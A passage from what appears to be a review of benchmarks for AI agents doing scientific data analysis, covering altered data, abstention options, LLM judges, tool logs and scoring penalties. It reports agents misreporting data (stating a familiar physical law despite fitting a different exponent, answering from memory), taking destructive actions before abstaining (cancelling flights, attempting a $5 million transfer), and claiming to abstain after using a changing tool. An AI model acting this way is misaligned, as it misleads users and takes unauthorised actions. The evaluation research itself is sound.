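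A builder can avoid much of this dispute by asking the agent separately which option the supplied files support and which option is true. An agent that answers "PAX7" to the first question and "PECAM1, because the labels look swapped" to the second has followed the data and used background knowledge well. An agent that answers "PECAM1" to both has misreported the file.

Making the altered data consistent throughout also helps. Chauhan simulates physical systems with changed laws, such as a gravity-like force that weakens with distance to the power 2.3 instead of 2, and gives the variables neutral names. Every observation obeys the changed law, so there is no swapped label to discover. An agent in Claude Code found the altered exponent in four of five runs with this force, but in only one of five runs with altered air resistance, where the force grows with speed to the power 1.6 instead of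 1. In one failed run, the agent's own fit gave an exponent of about 1.54, but it reported the familiar law because that was simpler.

Still, all five air-resistance answers predicted new data well enough to pass, so the two laws may have fit the observations almost equally well. Chauhan had graded only 22 of 60 planned trials, two of those 22 with familiar laws, and doesn't claim that prior knowledge caused the failures.

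### Adding an option to abstain

To see how much of the withdrawal result came from the forced choice, Zhang and Li added an option stating that the data are insufficient to determine the answer. They repeated the 18 questions with the three Claude models, for 486 runs in total.

| Version | Chose to abstain (%) | Official credit without the option (%) | Official credit with the option (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
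| Original | 0 | 95 | 97 |
| Withdrawal | 57 | 77 | 31 |
| Flip | 6 | 30 | 21 |

The agents never abstained when the evidence was there, so the option to abstain did not reduce their accuracy. Without the option, when asked which cells have an active TMPRSS2 gene, Sonnet noticed that the gene was missing from the file but still chose a cell type, partly from memory, and described the answer as low-confidence. With it, Sonnet abstained on the same file. As with Li and Gu's Qwen3 models, part of the problem seems to be how the questions are posed.

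The option to abstain helps less with marker-gene questions, which agents still answer by elimination. It isn't meant to help with flips, where the files support an answer and the benchmark counts abstaining as a mistake. An agent that suspects swapped labels might still abstain, but very few did. Some may have thought their knowledge of the genes settled the question despite the labels. A separate option for "the data appear to contain an error" would show when agents suspected a problem.

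### Judges that follow the answer key

Many benchmarks use an LLM judge, a language model that grades another model's answer or trajectory. Zhang and Li tested whether such a judge rewards agents for following the evidence. They gave two judges, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the question, the original answer key, a shortened trajectory and the final answer. They did not tell the judges that the data might have been edited.

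The flip AUC measures the probability that a judge gives a higher score to a run that follows the flip than to one that doesn't. Random scoring would give 0.5.

| Evaluator | Flip AUC |
|---|---|
| Official benchmark score | 0.11 |
| Opus, standard prompt | 0.12 |
| GPT, standard prompt | 0.10 |
| Opus, grounding prompt | 0.83 |
| GPT, grounding prompt | 0.73 |

Under the standard prompt, the judges nearly always preferred the agent that ignored the changed evidence. The grounding prompt adds that matching the key isn't sufficient and that an answer must score low if the agent's own analysis doesn't support it. With this prompt, the judges' preference reversed, and they didn't become more sensitive to harmless edits. When Sonnet answered from memory after TMPRSS2 was deleted, the Opus judge gave the answer 6 out of 10 under the standard prompt and 2 under the grounding prompt.

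The scores are low partly because the judges' key was wrong for the flipped file. Most builders want a judge to mark an answer as incorrect when it doesn't match the key. But keys can be wrong without any editing, as four of the 22 candidate questions showed, and a judge that always defers to the key will repeat those errors. Checking whether the judges agreed would not have revealed the problem, since their overall scores correlated at 0.91.

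Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, reaches a similar conclusion with a simulated customer-support desk. He inserted faults into correct runs, such as a refund without the required eligibility check, and compared each faulty run with its original. Four of the fault types leave the final reply unchanged. A judge that saw only the customer's request and the final reply flagged between 34% and 76% of faults in these types, but it flagged the matching correct runs just as often because the text it read was identical.

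The same model flagged every one of these faults, and none of 100 correct runs, when it could see all the steps and was told to check each one. When it saw the steps but was told to judge only the reply, the gap between its flag rates on faulty and correct runs fell from 100 to 69 percentage points, so the instructions matter as well as the information. These high rates may not carry over to science, because a support desk with a written procedure is much easier to check than an open-ended analysis. Zhang and Li also have not yet compared their judges with human graders. Testing a judge on pairs of runs with a known difference is useful in both settings.

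### Few questions and handmade edits

All the EGA figures come from 18 questions, six of which ask for a marker gene. Zhang and Li estimate the uncertainty by resampling whole questions, and the intervals are wide. Opus followed 59% of flips, with a 95% interval from 39% to 80%. Halving that width would take roughly four times as many questions, or about 72, but BAISBench has only 22 candidate questions. The results show that accuracy and grounding can differ greatly, but they are too uncertain to rank the models.

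Luo and colleagues tested bioinformaticians on the original BAISBench questions, but Zhang and Li ran only agents on the edited files, so there is no human score to compare with. If experts also kept PECAM1 after the flip, an EGA of 41% would look less alarming.

Building each edit by hand takes expert time, and testing four versions and a condition without data three times each requires 15 runs per question for every model. Rewolinski and colleagues avoid the manual work by shuffling each column separately, which breaks the relationships between columns in any table. They call the shuffled data "null", but it corresponds to the withdrawal version here. The agent still sometimes reported a strong relationship in the shuffled data, because it either misinterpreted statistical significance or relied on whichever test gave the lowest p-value.

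Shuffling works for questions about relationships, but it doesn't remove the evidence for every kind of answer. Shuffling a column leaves its median unchanged and usually changes a filtered median to another number that is just as easy to compute. Shuffling also can't produce a flip, because it doesn't create evidence for a new answer.

A builder who generates the data can automate all the versions. In a simulated fermentation project, the builder could reverse the rule that links temperature to ethanol and regenerate the files, which flips the answer without swapping labels. Leaving out the ethanol column produces the withdrawal version, and the program that computed the first answer can check both. The benchmark also tests prior knowledge only if the original rule is one the model has already learned, such as yeast making less ethanol when the temperature gets too high.

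## Giving the model tools and checking how it used them

An agent can see the files only through the tools the builder gives it, so the choice of tools affects its score. A record of how the agent used the tools can help explain that score.

In InfiniteScienceGym, Bentham and Srikumar give every agent the same four functions.

| Function | What it returns |
|---|---|
| list_directory | Folders and files under a given path, to a chosen depth |
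| read_text_file | A text file, or only its first or last lines |
| read_binary_file | A file such as an Excel table, encoded as a long string of characters |
| run_python_code | The output of a block of Python code, or the error it produced |

The Python interpreter has the usual data-science libraries and stops any code that exceeds 60 seconds or 512 MB. Code running in it can call the functions that list folders and read files, so an agent can write one loop that opens 400 files, filters their rows and prints a single median. Without this feature, the agent would have to load every file into its context window, the text that a model can take in at once, and copy the numbers into its code. Excel files would be even harder to handle this way, because a model can't read them until a program decodes them. Of the 500 test questions, 87 concern repositories with Excel files.

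At the end of a run, the agent returns a JSON object with one field, "answer", which contains either the answer or the words "not possible". This separates the answer from any reasoning around it, so a program can grade it. Fewer than 3% of responses broke the format, and for those the grader used the whole final response, which is less strict than DiscRun-Bench's original parser.

### How limits and harnesses change a score

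A limit of 60 seconds is ample for reading one file but may be too short for a whole repository. Suppose the simulator takes a fifth of a second to generate and deliver each file. A script that reads 417 files would then need about 83 seconds, and the interpreter would stop it. A capable agent would split the work into batches, but another might conclude that the data are unavailable and abstain. The builder can guard against this by running the reference solution under the same limits to confirm that every answerable question can be answered within them.

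The builder also has to decide how to score a run that hits a limit. In AgentAbstain, the benchmark of paired tasks, Liu and colleagues allow each agent 30 turns and exclude runs that end without a usable response. Only 83 of nearly 9,000 runs ended this way, 77 of them because the agent ran out of turns, and counting them as failures barely changed the ranking. On a benchmark where agents run out of turns more often, excluding these runs would favour an agent that keeps searching until its turns run out over one that stops and answers wrongly. It is safer to count such runs as failures and report their number separately.

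The harness can affect results as much as the limits do. Bentham and Srikumar ran GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 through the companies' own interfaces, which manage the sequence of tool calls, with reasoning effort set to medium. They ran the three open-weight models in smolagents, a software library, using a loop that alternates between written reasoning and tool calls. Some of the commercial models' lead could therefore come from the harness, but the experiment can't show how much.

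Zheng, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *E-Bench*, show how much changing only the tools can affect a model's score. They built synthetic databases that imitate a video game, a music service and a meeting app, and wrote 323 tasks that require an agent to find information and then change the database. Eleven models attempted the tasks twice, first with only each product's functions and then with a Python tool that could call those functions. Every model scored higher with Python, but the gains varied widely. Kimi-K3 rose from 73.8% to 77.6%, Claude Opus 4.8 from 68.8% to 81.1%, and Gemini 3.5 Flash from 42.6% to 62.5%. Opus replaced Kimi-K3 in first place when the models had Python.

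Adding Python is a bigger change than swapping one harness for another with the same tools. Liu and colleagues tested such a swap by running four of their models in a different harness. Open-weight models had abstained less accurately than closed ones, 53% against 62%, and the swap did not remove the gap. So a difference between harnesses doesn't necessarily explain a difference between models, but a benchmark builder can only find out by running at least one model in both harnesses. Using one harness for all models avoids this problem, although it may suit some models better than others.

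### Counting the rows of one file

Bentham and Srikumar print two complete attempts at one of their simpler questions. The question gives the full path of a file in repository 23, the encryption project with contradictory folder names, and asks how many rows of data the file contains. The answer is 163.

Gemma 3 27B took six steps to list folders, starting from the top of the repository, to confirm that the file existed. It then opened the file without limiting the number of lines, so the whole table went into its context window. After looking at the table, it reported 157 rows.

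GPT-5.4 read the first 40 lines of the file, which were enough to show its structure. It then wrote a short Python program that loaded the file and counted the records. The program printed 163, and GPT-5.4 returned that number.

Gemma found the right file and read all of it, but made the mistake of counting by eye. Its count is off by less than 4%, and Gemma didn't label it as an estimate. GPT-5.4's count is also easier to check because anyone can rerun the code.

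### Do more tool calls help?

Across the five models, accuracy rose with the average number of tool calls but not with the number of tokens. GPT-5.4 was the most accurate and used the fewest tokens, about 24,000 per question. Bentham and Srikumar explain that weaker models load large amounts of data into their context windows, whereas stronger ones compute what they need in code. In the row-counting example, Gemma made seven calls to list or read data and got the count wrong, while GPT-5.4 needed only two calls. This example fits their explanation but goes against the pattern for tool calls.

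Five models are too few to establish a correlation. With five points, a correlation coefficient has to exceed 0.88 to be statistically significant at the 5% level. The models also differ in size, training and harness, not just in how often they call tools. And making more calls may be a result of doing well, because an agent that finds the right folder still has to open the files, filter the rows and compute the statistic, while one that gets lost early may guess.

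*SciAgentGym* (Shen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested models on problems that require scientific software tools and found a weak negative correlation (−0.18) between the number of tool calls and success. Qwen3-VL-8B averaged 16.6 calls per task and solved 23% of the tasks, while GPT-5 averaged 3.4 calls and solved 41%. The weaker models often got stuck repeating similar calls without gaining new information.

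In E-Bench, more tool calls went with higher accuracy only when the agents didn't have Python. Zheng and colleagues compared each model's accuracy in each of the three products with its number of tool calls. The correlation was +0.57 without Python and −0.36 with it, on the same tasks and with the same models. Without Python, each lookup takes its own call, so an agent that makes few calls has probably stopped too early. With Python, one call can replace dozens, and the average fell from 60 calls per task to 16.

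A count of tool calls is hard to interpret without knowing what one call can do. To find out whether extra calls help a particular model, a benchmark builder could run it on the same questions with randomly assigned limits of, say, 5, 10 or 20 calls. If accuracy rises with the limit, the extra calls help.

### Labelling the first error

Tool logs can also show where an analysis went wrong. Bentham and Srikumar examined 100 wrong answers from each model, all to questions paraphrased by GPT-OSS 20B, and labelled each with the first error they found. The labels follow the order of the work:

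1. **Navigation:** finding the right folders and files.
2. **Schema grounding:** matching the terms in the question to columns and to parts of the path.
3. **Filtering:** selecting the right files and rows.
4. **Computation:** calculating the requested statistic.
5. **Abstention:** deciding whether the question has an answer.
6. **Formatting:** returning the answer in the required form.

Filtering errors were common in all five models. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 made fewer errors in the two steps before filtering, so they usually got further before failing. OpenAI's interface does not reveal GPT-5.4's reasoning, so the annotators had to infer its errors from only its tool calls, their results and the final answer.

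The equal sample sizes make the models look more alike than they are. GPT-5.4 answered about 260 of the 500 paraphrased questions wrongly, and Gemma about 384. If filtering accounted for 30% of the errors in each sample, the same rate across all errors would mean about 78 questions for GPT-5.4 and 115 for Gemma.

Early failures also distort the share of abstention errors. Suppose two agents each attempt 100 unanswerable questions, and every earlier error leads to a wrong answer.

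| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Makes an earlier error | 80 | 10 |
| Reaches the decision and abstains | 10 | 72 |
| Reaches the decision but answers anyway | 10 | 18 |
| *Abstention errors as a share of all errors* | *11%* | *64%* |
| *Wrong decisions as a share of those reached* | *50%* | *20%* |

Agent A makes the wrong decision about whether to abstain half the time, compared with a fifth of the time for agent B. Agent A's error labels make it seem to have little trouble with abstention.

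By removing the earlier steps, a builder can more directly measure how the agent decides whether to answer. Some of the question types already name the file, which takes away most of the navigation. The builder could also give the agent the exact column names and filter code, then ask for the statistic. If the filtered table is empty and the agent still returns a number, the mistake was its decision to answer.

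### Checking whether the agent read the data

Bentham and Srikumar suggest using the simulator to check whether an agent accessed the data its answer required. They leave this for future work, but most of what the check needs already exists. The question generator can identify which files a question depends on, and the agent can obtain those files only through the reading functions.

Suppose an agent has to find the median glucose level across 25 files. If the log shows that the agent opened only 10 of them, it did not have the evidence for its answer, even if the number is right. The builder could report the share of required files that each agent opened, here 40%, next to its accuracy.

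The reading functions should write this log themselves. An agent that opens 25 files in a loop makes only one call to Python, so a log of the model's calls would not show the individual reads. The log should also record how many lines each read returned, because otherwise GPT-5.4's 40-line preview would count as reading the whole file. The tool names also need checking, because two entries in the printed version of Gemma's attempt have the names of the listing and reading functions swapped. A program that relied on those names would report that Gemma never opened the file.

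The same check can separate justified abstentions from lucky ones. If a filter leaves no rows in any of the 25 files, the agent has to examine all of them before it can know that there is no median. An agent that replies "not possible" after opening one file gets the same mark as one that did the full search, but it would fail this check. If no file matches the conditions, there is nothing to open, so the builder should check that the agent listed the relevant folders.

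An agent can still open a file and answer from memory, as the tendon question showed. The check also wouldn't have caught Gemma's miscount, because Gemma had read every row. But the check takes almost no effort to run.

### When the agent should stop

AgentAbstain uses the log in scoring. It has 42 simulated environments, such as an email account, a shop's order system and a file store, with 541 tools in total. Of these, 365 only look up or verify information, and the other 176 change something, for instance by sending an email or deleting a file.

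Liu and colleagues use eight kinds of change to turn a task the agent should carry out into a paired task it should decline. The last column gives the average percentage of pairs that the 17 models handled correctly.

| Reason to abstain | Example | Pairs correct (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Missing detail | The request to find a boarding pass no longer gives the booking code | 51 |
| Ambiguous action | "Finalize" a draft email could mean save it or send it | 39 |
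| Contradictory demands | Find a nonstop flight with at least one stop | 33 |
| High stakes | Delete everything in a folder after copying one file | 36 |
| Missing tool | The only tool that can verify eligibility is gone | 67 |
| Failing tool | The search for data-breach records always returns an error | 56 |
| Conflicting evidence | A GPS log gives inconsistent locations for the same period | 28 |
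| Risk found during the task | The retrieved records carry a confidentiality tag | 55 |

The agent can recognise the first five problems from the request or the list of tools. The other three appear only after it starts work, and in 74% of failures on those tasks the agent had seen the problem in a tool's output but carried on. Models tested on GeneBench-Pro similarly noticed faults without acting on them.

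#### Why guessing earns at most 25%

The main score is paired accuracy, the share of pairs in which the agent handles both tasks correctly. Suppose an agent ignores the content of the tasks and acts with probability p. It handles the first task correctly with a probability of at most p and the second with a probability of at most 1 − p. Its chance of getting both right is therefore at most

p × (1 − p)

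which is largest when p is one half, at 0.25. An agent that always acts scores zero, and so does one that always refuses. Averaged over single tasks, by contrast, either of them could score 50%.

Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest paired accuracy, 59.5%, but was statistically tied with Claude Opus 4.7 at 59.4%. Gemini did better than Opus on tasks the models should carry out (90.5% to 76.5%) but worse on those they should decline (65.4% to 79.0%). If success on the two tasks in a pair were independent, Gemini's paired accuracy would be 0.905 × 0.654, or 59.2%, which is almost exactly its score. Each model ran each task once, and the margin of error is about 5.5 percentage points, so small differences in the ranking mean little. Newer models have since replaced the leading ones.

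Someone writing data-analysis questions could use paired accuracy for answerable and unanswerable questions that differ in one filter value. Guessing would then score far below 25%, because the agent would also have to compute the right number for the answerable version.

#### Abstaining after the damage is done

In 131 of the pairs, the agent is supposed to change something, and a program searches the log for calls to the tools that make the change. On a task that the agent should decline, it passes only if it called none of these tools and an LLM judge decides that its final message declines or asks for clarification.

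Both conditions are necessary because an agent can act first and abstain later. In one task, seven models cancelled a flight and only then pointed out that the instructions for rebooking it were contradictory. A judge that reads only the final message might credit them with caution even though they had already cancelled the flight. Agents acted before abstaining in 115 runs, or 2.6% of those in which they should have abstained. GPT-5.1 did so in about one in ten such runs on tasks that involve a change.

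The log can also show failed attempts. Three models tried to transfer $5 million when they should have stopped, and only the simulated account's low balance prevented the payment. E-Bench compares the final database with the correct one, so it would miss a blocked transfer. However, AgentAbstain's program checks only the names of the tools, so on a task the agent should carry out, it would accept an email to the wrong person.

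#### Half the pairs depend on a judge

The other 132 pairs ask for a report or an analysis, so they are the closest to scientific data work. In one, the agent must combine several logs to work out where a person was during two peaks in heart rate. In the version it should decline, the GPS log has contradictory entries for the second peak.

Here the score depends on the LLM judge alone. The judge, GPT-5.4, reads the final message but not the log, and decides whether the agent abstained. It seems to do this well, since it agreed with the majority of three human annotators on 196 of 200 responses, and with a second group on 78 of 80. Still, the choice of judge affects the result. Gemini's paired accuracy was 55.1% with Claude Haiku 4.5 as judge and 64.2% with GLM-5.

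A more serious limitation is that nobody checks whether the report is correct. If the GPS log is consistent, an agent passes by giving an answer, even if it names the wrong place or never opened the log. The judge is also told to count a clear report of conflicting evidence as abstention, so an agent could pass as having abstained if it points out the conflict and then explains which location is more likely, although that is closer to adding a caveat.

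Some failures have already passed because there is no log check. A few of the altered reporting tasks tempt the agent to use a tool that changes something, and in 17 runs the agent used one, said it had abstained, and still passed. For data analysis, a builder could replace most of the judge's work with a known correct answer and a check that the agent read the required files.

### Long chains of scientific tools

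Most of InfiniteScienceGym's questions need only a few steps. SciAgentGym tests longer chains of steps, with 1,780 tools for physics, chemistry, biology and materials science. In one chemistry problem, the agent converts the names of several molecules into structures, calculates their shapes and picks the one that best fits a binding pocket. Shen and colleagues divided its 259 tasks into three levels by the number of steps. An agent solves a task only if it answers every sub-question correctly.

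| Model | Up to 3 steps (%) | 4 to 7 steps (%) | 8 or more steps (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 58.8 | 38.4 | 34.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 57.4 | 36.5 | 20.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B Instruct | 57.1 | 22.6 | 4.6 |
| *Average of all models* | *47.4* | *28.0* | *16.4* |

Shen and colleagues conclude that models struggle to keep their reasoning coherent over long workflows, but GPT-5's lower score on longer tasks is not evidence that its reasoning got worse as the chain went on. An agent that is equally reliable at every step will still fail more often on longer tasks because it has more chances to fail. If the short tasks had three steps each, GPT-5's 58.8% would mean that it got each step right about 84% of the time. At that rate it would complete eight steps 24% of the time, and it actually solved 34.6% of the longest tasks.

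Qwen's fall to 4.6% is much steeper, but the same calculation could explain most of it. If the short tasks averaged two steps and the long ones ten, the calculation would predict about 6%.

The logs give more direct evidence of problems. Shen and colleagues analysed 6,617 errors in the runs and found that the median model responded to only a third of them. Claude Sonnet 4 often recovered from mistakes late in a task, whereas Qwen3-VL-8B became less likely to recover as the task went on.

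GPT-5 solved 32.3% of the tasks by reasoning alone and 41.3% with tools, so a correct answer is limited evidence that it used the tools well.

GPT-5 has had several successors, so these figures provide little evidence of what current models can do. E-Bench has more recent results, although its tasks involve product databases rather than science. Kimi-K3 succeeded in 73.8% of its attempts without Python, on tasks that took the models an average of 60 tool calls. It succeeded in all three attempts on 58.8% of the tasks and in at least one on 87.6%. Newer models can complete long chains of tool calls, but Kimi-K3's success varied between attempts on more than a quarter of the tasks.

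A builder can measure the effect of task length by keeping the question the same and changing only the amount of work, which is easy with generated data. The agent could compute the same filtered median from one file, then from five files in one folder, then from 40 files across several folders. If accuracy falls, the builder can check the log of file reads to see whether the agent stopped reading too early or made a mistake with data it had read.

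## Scoring answers and abstentions

Suppose an agent thinks there is a 30% chance that its answer for a median glucose level is right. It can report the number or say that it couldn't work out the answer. If the benchmark gives one point for a correct answer and nothing for any other response, the agent does best by guessing, because reporting the number earns 0.3 points on average and abstaining earns none.

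Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, prove that when wrong answers and abstentions both score zero, answering has a higher expected score than abstaining as long as the model gives some answer a chance of being right. They also checked ten widely used benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know".

Developers who choose between models by accuracy will tend to favour models that guess. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, show this with 4,326 short factual questions. They had four models answer each question twice and abstain if the two answers were inconsistent. For Gemini 3 Pro, this cut wrong answers from 28% to 9% of questions. It also cut accuracy from 71% to 61%, so a developer comparing only accuracy would choose the version without this rule.

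### Charging for wrong answers

Some school exams discourage guessing by deducting marks for errors, and Kalai and colleagues propose the same for language models. A correct answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0, and an error costs t/(1 − t) points. Here t is the confidence that an agent should have before it answers. If an agent's answer has a probability p of being right, answering earns on average

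p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

This is above zero when p(1 − t) > (1 − p)t, which simplifies to p > t. The table gives the average points from answering at three levels of confidence.

| Threshold t | Cost of an error | 30% sure | 80% sure | 95% sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| 0.5 | 1 | −0.40 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −1.80 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −6.00 | −1.00 | 0.50 |

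An agent that is 80% sure should answer at a threshold of 0.5 and abstain at 0.9. (The 2025 paper prints the cost at 0.75 as 2, which is a mistake.)

Kalai and colleagues say the prompt should state the penalty for a wrong answer. Otherwise, whether a model that answers often ranks above one that abstains often can depend on a penalty that neither was given. In their 2026 experiment, models abstained more when the stated penalty was higher, but still far too rarely. When the penalty was 3 or 9 points per error, all four models scored below zero, so they would have scored higher by never answering.

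*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) describes an earlier method that trained models with confidence targets in the prompt, but the models didn't learn to adjust their behavior to the target. A benchmark builder should therefore test each agent at two or more penalties and check that it abstains more at the higher one. Real users rarely state a penalty, as Kalai and colleagues acknowledge, so a version without one is still worth running.

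### When abstaining is the right answer

The proof that guessing always has a higher expected score than abstaining assumes that abstaining scores zero. That assumption fails on a benchmark with unanswerable questions, where abstaining can score a full point. Suppose an agent thinks there is a 40% chance that its median is right, a 25% chance that the question has no answer, and a 35% chance that it made a mistake on an answerable question. Under plain accuracy, its expected score is 0.40 if it reports the median and 0.25 if it abstains, so it still does better by reporting an answer that it thinks is 60% likely to be wrong.

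Researchers who work on database questions have developed a score for this case. Their systems translate a question into SQL, a language for querying databases, and some questions ask for things the database doesn't contain. Lee, Chay and colleagues (2024), in *TrustSQL*, give these points:

| Question | Correct answer | Wrong answer | Abstention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answerable | 1 | −c | 0 |
| Unanswerable | none exists | −c | 1 |

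The benchmark's builder chooses c, the penalty for a wrong answer. If p is the chance that the agent's answer is correct and u is the chance that the question is unanswerable, the agent should answer when p − c(1 − p) is greater than u. With c = 1 and u = 0.25, it should answer only if it is more than 62.5% sure. If abstaining never earned a point, the threshold would be 50%.

A competition on hospital records used this score with a penalty of 10. *Overview of the EHRSQL 2024 Shared Task on Reliable Text-to-SQL Modeling* (Lee, Kweon and colleagues, 2024) reports the eight teams' results on 1,167 questions, a fifth of them unanswerable. The last column below follows from the difference between the two scores and isn't in the published results.

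| System | Score with c = 0 | Score with c = 10 | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| LG AI Research & KAIST (1st) | 88.2 | 81.3 | 8 |
| AIRI NLP (5th) | 68.9 | 44.0 | 29 |
| LTRC-IIITH (6th) | 66.8 | 43.7 | 27 |
| Project PRIMUS (8th) | 14.1 | −713.4 | 849 |
| Always abstain | 20.0 | 20.0 | 0 |

The winners gave only eight wrong answers and abstained unnecessarily about 130 times. The ranking depends partly on the penalty, c. If c were above about 12, LTRC-IIITH would move from sixth to fifth place, because it made two fewer errors than the team above it.

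One team also set its abstention threshold from the share of unanswerable questions in the public practice set, which worked because the hidden test set had the same share. Benchmark builders can prevent this by using a different share in the hidden set.

TrustSQL shows a weakness of this score. Half of its questions are unanswerable, so a program that always abstains scores 50 at any penalty. Lee and colleagues tested 14 systems on four databases, and with a penalty of 10, only 2 of the 56 results were above 50. One of these results was 50.1, from a system that answered one question and abstained on the other 1,053. The systems used models from 2024 or earlier, but a program that always abstains would still score 50 however good newer models are. Lee and colleagues argue that a system that always abstains may be more reliable than one that always answers. It does less harm, but it isn't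 useful because it never answers a question.

The trouble is that abstaining can mean two different things. An agent may have established that the data contain no answer, or it may have failed to find one. The builder could offer a separate reply for each:

- **"Not possible"** means that the data don't determine an answer. It earns 1 point if true and costs c points if false.
- **"Unsure"** means that the agent couldn't work it out. It always earns 0.

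A false "not possible" deserves a penalty because it could lead a laboratory to repeat an experiment unnecessarily. The agent should then follow the original rule for both numbers and "not possible", giving either reply only if it is more than t confident. On InfiniteScienceGym's questions, a program that always replied "not possible" would score −44% with c = 1.

### Coverage and risk

Four figures describe how an agent divides its responses between answers and abstentions.

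- **Abstention recall** is the share of unanswerable questions on which it abstained.
- **Abstention precision** is the share of its abstentions that were right.
- **Coverage** is the share of all questions that it answered.
- **Risk** is the share of its answers that were wrong.

If the agent gives a confidence for each answer, the builder can drop the least confident answers and compute the risk again. Repeating this at many cutoffs produces a risk-coverage curve. If the confidence is informative, risk falls as coverage falls. The area under the curve summarises the risk across all levels of coverage, and a smaller area is better.

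An agent can state its confidence, or the builder can run it several times and count how often it gives the same answer. One TrustSQL system wrote five queries per question and answered only if all five agreed. On the flight database, it scored 41 with a penalty of 10, while a similar system that wrote one query per question scored −190.

Abdaljalil, Serpedin and Kurban (2026), in *Knowing When Not to Answer*, computed these curves for scientific claims from the SciFact dataset and questions about medical abstracts from PubMedQA. A language model splits each claim or question into conditions, and they tested six models for this step. A smaller model then checks whether sentences in the evidence support or contradict each condition. Confidence is high if the evidence strongly supports or strongly contradicts at least one essential condition.

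Abdaljalil and colleagues write that abstaining often halves the risk on both datasets, but their results at high coverage don't show this. On PubMedQA, the version with GPT-4o-mini was wrong on 51.5% of all questions. After dropping the least confident fifth of its answers, it was wrong on 56.0% of the rest, so about 13 of every 20 discarded answers must have been right. Risk also rose for the other five models, so any large gains must come at much lower coverage.

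On SciFact, risk fell from about 60% to 51% when Abdaljalil and colleagues' system dropped a fifth of its answers. But the SciFact results can't show whether the system distinguishes true claims from false ones, because every claim in the test has the same correct label. This follows from another test, in which they switched off the evidence check and the system scored 100% by giving every claim the same noncommittal label. They call that score a degenerate result and use it to argue that the evidence check is needed, but it is better evidence of this problem with the test set.

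### Where GPT-5.4 loses its points

In InfiniteScienceGym, GPT-5.4 was right on 49.2% of the template questions. Bentham and Srikumar don't give its accuracy on answerable and unanswerable questions separately, but they do say that its abstention precision and recall both lie between 80% and 83%. If both are 82%, the 500 questions divide roughly like this:

| | Correct answer | Wrong answer | Abstention |
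|---|---|---|---|
| 361 answerable questions | 132 | 204 | 25 |
| 139 unanswerable questions | none exists | 25 | 114 |

On this estimate, GPT-5.4 answered only about 37% of the answerable questions correctly. The choice of 82% matters little, since any values from 80% to 83% give estimates between 36% and 38%. A bigger uncertainty is whether the precision and recall cover the paraphrased questions as well as the templates. If they do, the accuracy to use is the average over all four wordings, 44.8%, and the estimate falls to about 31%. The same calculation for Claude Opus 4.6 on the templates gives about 29%.

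GPT-5.4's accuracy would have risen by 41 points if it had got every answerable question it attempted right, compared with 5 points if it had abstained on every unanswerable question. About four in five of its errors were wrong answers to answerable questions. Bentham and Srikumar's abstract describes recognising unanswerable questions as "a major weakness", which seems to be the wrong emphasis for this model. A wrong answer can come from the wrong file or filter as well as from the calculation itself. This agrees with Bentham and Srikumar's own error labels, in which filtering was a common problem for every model.

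Their emphasis fits the open-weight models better. Those models had high precision but low recall, so they often answered when no answer existed. GPT-5.4's 82% recall may include some lucky abstentions.

A user would care most about the risk. By this estimate, GPT-5.4 answered 361 questions and got 229 of them wrong, a risk of 63%. Under TrustSQL's scoring, a program that always abstained would score higher than GPT-5.4 at any penalty above about 0.47. So if a wrong number does even half as much harm as a right one does good, the user would be better off with the program. This comparison is somewhat unfair because the prompt didn't include the penalty for wrong answers, and GPT-5.4 might have abstained more often with that information.

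### Scoring well without opening a file

Always replying "not possible" scores 27.8% on this benchmark. Replying "yes" instead to the sixteen questions about whether the repository has a README file would raise the score to 31.0%, because the simulator writes a README for each project. That is higher than the score of any of the three open-weight models.

The open-weight models do have some skill that this program lacks, since all the models did well on the 45 questions about the README and its contents. But that means they did worse on the remaining questions than their overall scores suggest. If Gemma got nearly all of those 45 right, it got only about 17% of the other 455 right, while always replying "not possible" would score 31% on them.

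Benchmark builders should look for the best score a program can get from the question alone, for example by giving a fixed reply to each question type.

### Grading words and numbers

A program grades all the answers in InfiniteScienceGym, so no LLM judge can introduce the kind of bias that Zhang and Li found. But a program can reject good answers, and small details of its rules can affect which answers it accepts.

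For questions with a fixed set of options, the program ignores case and accepts a response that contains the right option and none of the others. A program that searched for plain strings would reject every correct abstention on a yes-or-no question, because "not possible" contains "no". GPT-5.4's high recall suggests that the actual grader avoids this, perhaps by matching whole words. But matching whole words would still reject a correct answer of "very low" if "low" were another option. It is safer to list the options in the prompt and require the answer to be exactly one of them.

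For whole numbers, the program tries to read the response as an integer. If that fails, it extracts a run of digits. This turns "163 rows" into 163, but it could turn "1,024" into 1. For decimals, the extracted number can include a decimal point but apparently not a minus sign, so "−0.42 (weak)" could become 0.42.

The rule for decimals has a more serious problem. Each question asks for two, three or four significant figures, but the grader compares one fewer. Suppose the question asks for two figures and the exact answer is 1.49.

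| Response | Distance from 1.49 | Rounded to one figure | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.7% | 2 | wrong |
| 1.4 | 6% | 1 | correct |
| 1.0 | 33% | 1 | correct |

The agent that computed 1.49 and rounded it as instructed fails, while an agent that was off by a third passes.

This assumes that the answer key keeps its extra digits and that the grader rounds. If the grader cuts off the extra digits instead, 1.5 passes, but an agent that computes 1.96 and reports 2.0 fails. Either way, about one in 20 correctly rounded answers would fail. Bentham and Srikumar's example doesn't show which rule they used. Its question requires three figures, and they accept 1.235 in place of 1.234 because both begin with 1.23, which is three figures, not two.

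At most 180 of the 500 questions call for a decimal, so failures of this kind could lower an agent's score by about two percentage points. They can't explain GPT-5.4's roughly 200 wrong answers. The unspecified variance formula could lower the score more.

A tolerance works better than counting significant figures. The builder could ask for four significant figures and accept anything within 0.1% of the key, since rounding to four figures changes a number by at most 0.05%. Answers close to zero, such as a very weak correlation, need a fixed margin instead, because 0.1% of such a small number is too strict. With a tolerance this tight, the builder must also specify the variance formula in the question.

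### How precise is a score from 500 questions?

Bentham and Srikumar give every accuracy a 95% confidence interval of ±0.2 percentage points. The usual formula for the half-width of such an interval is

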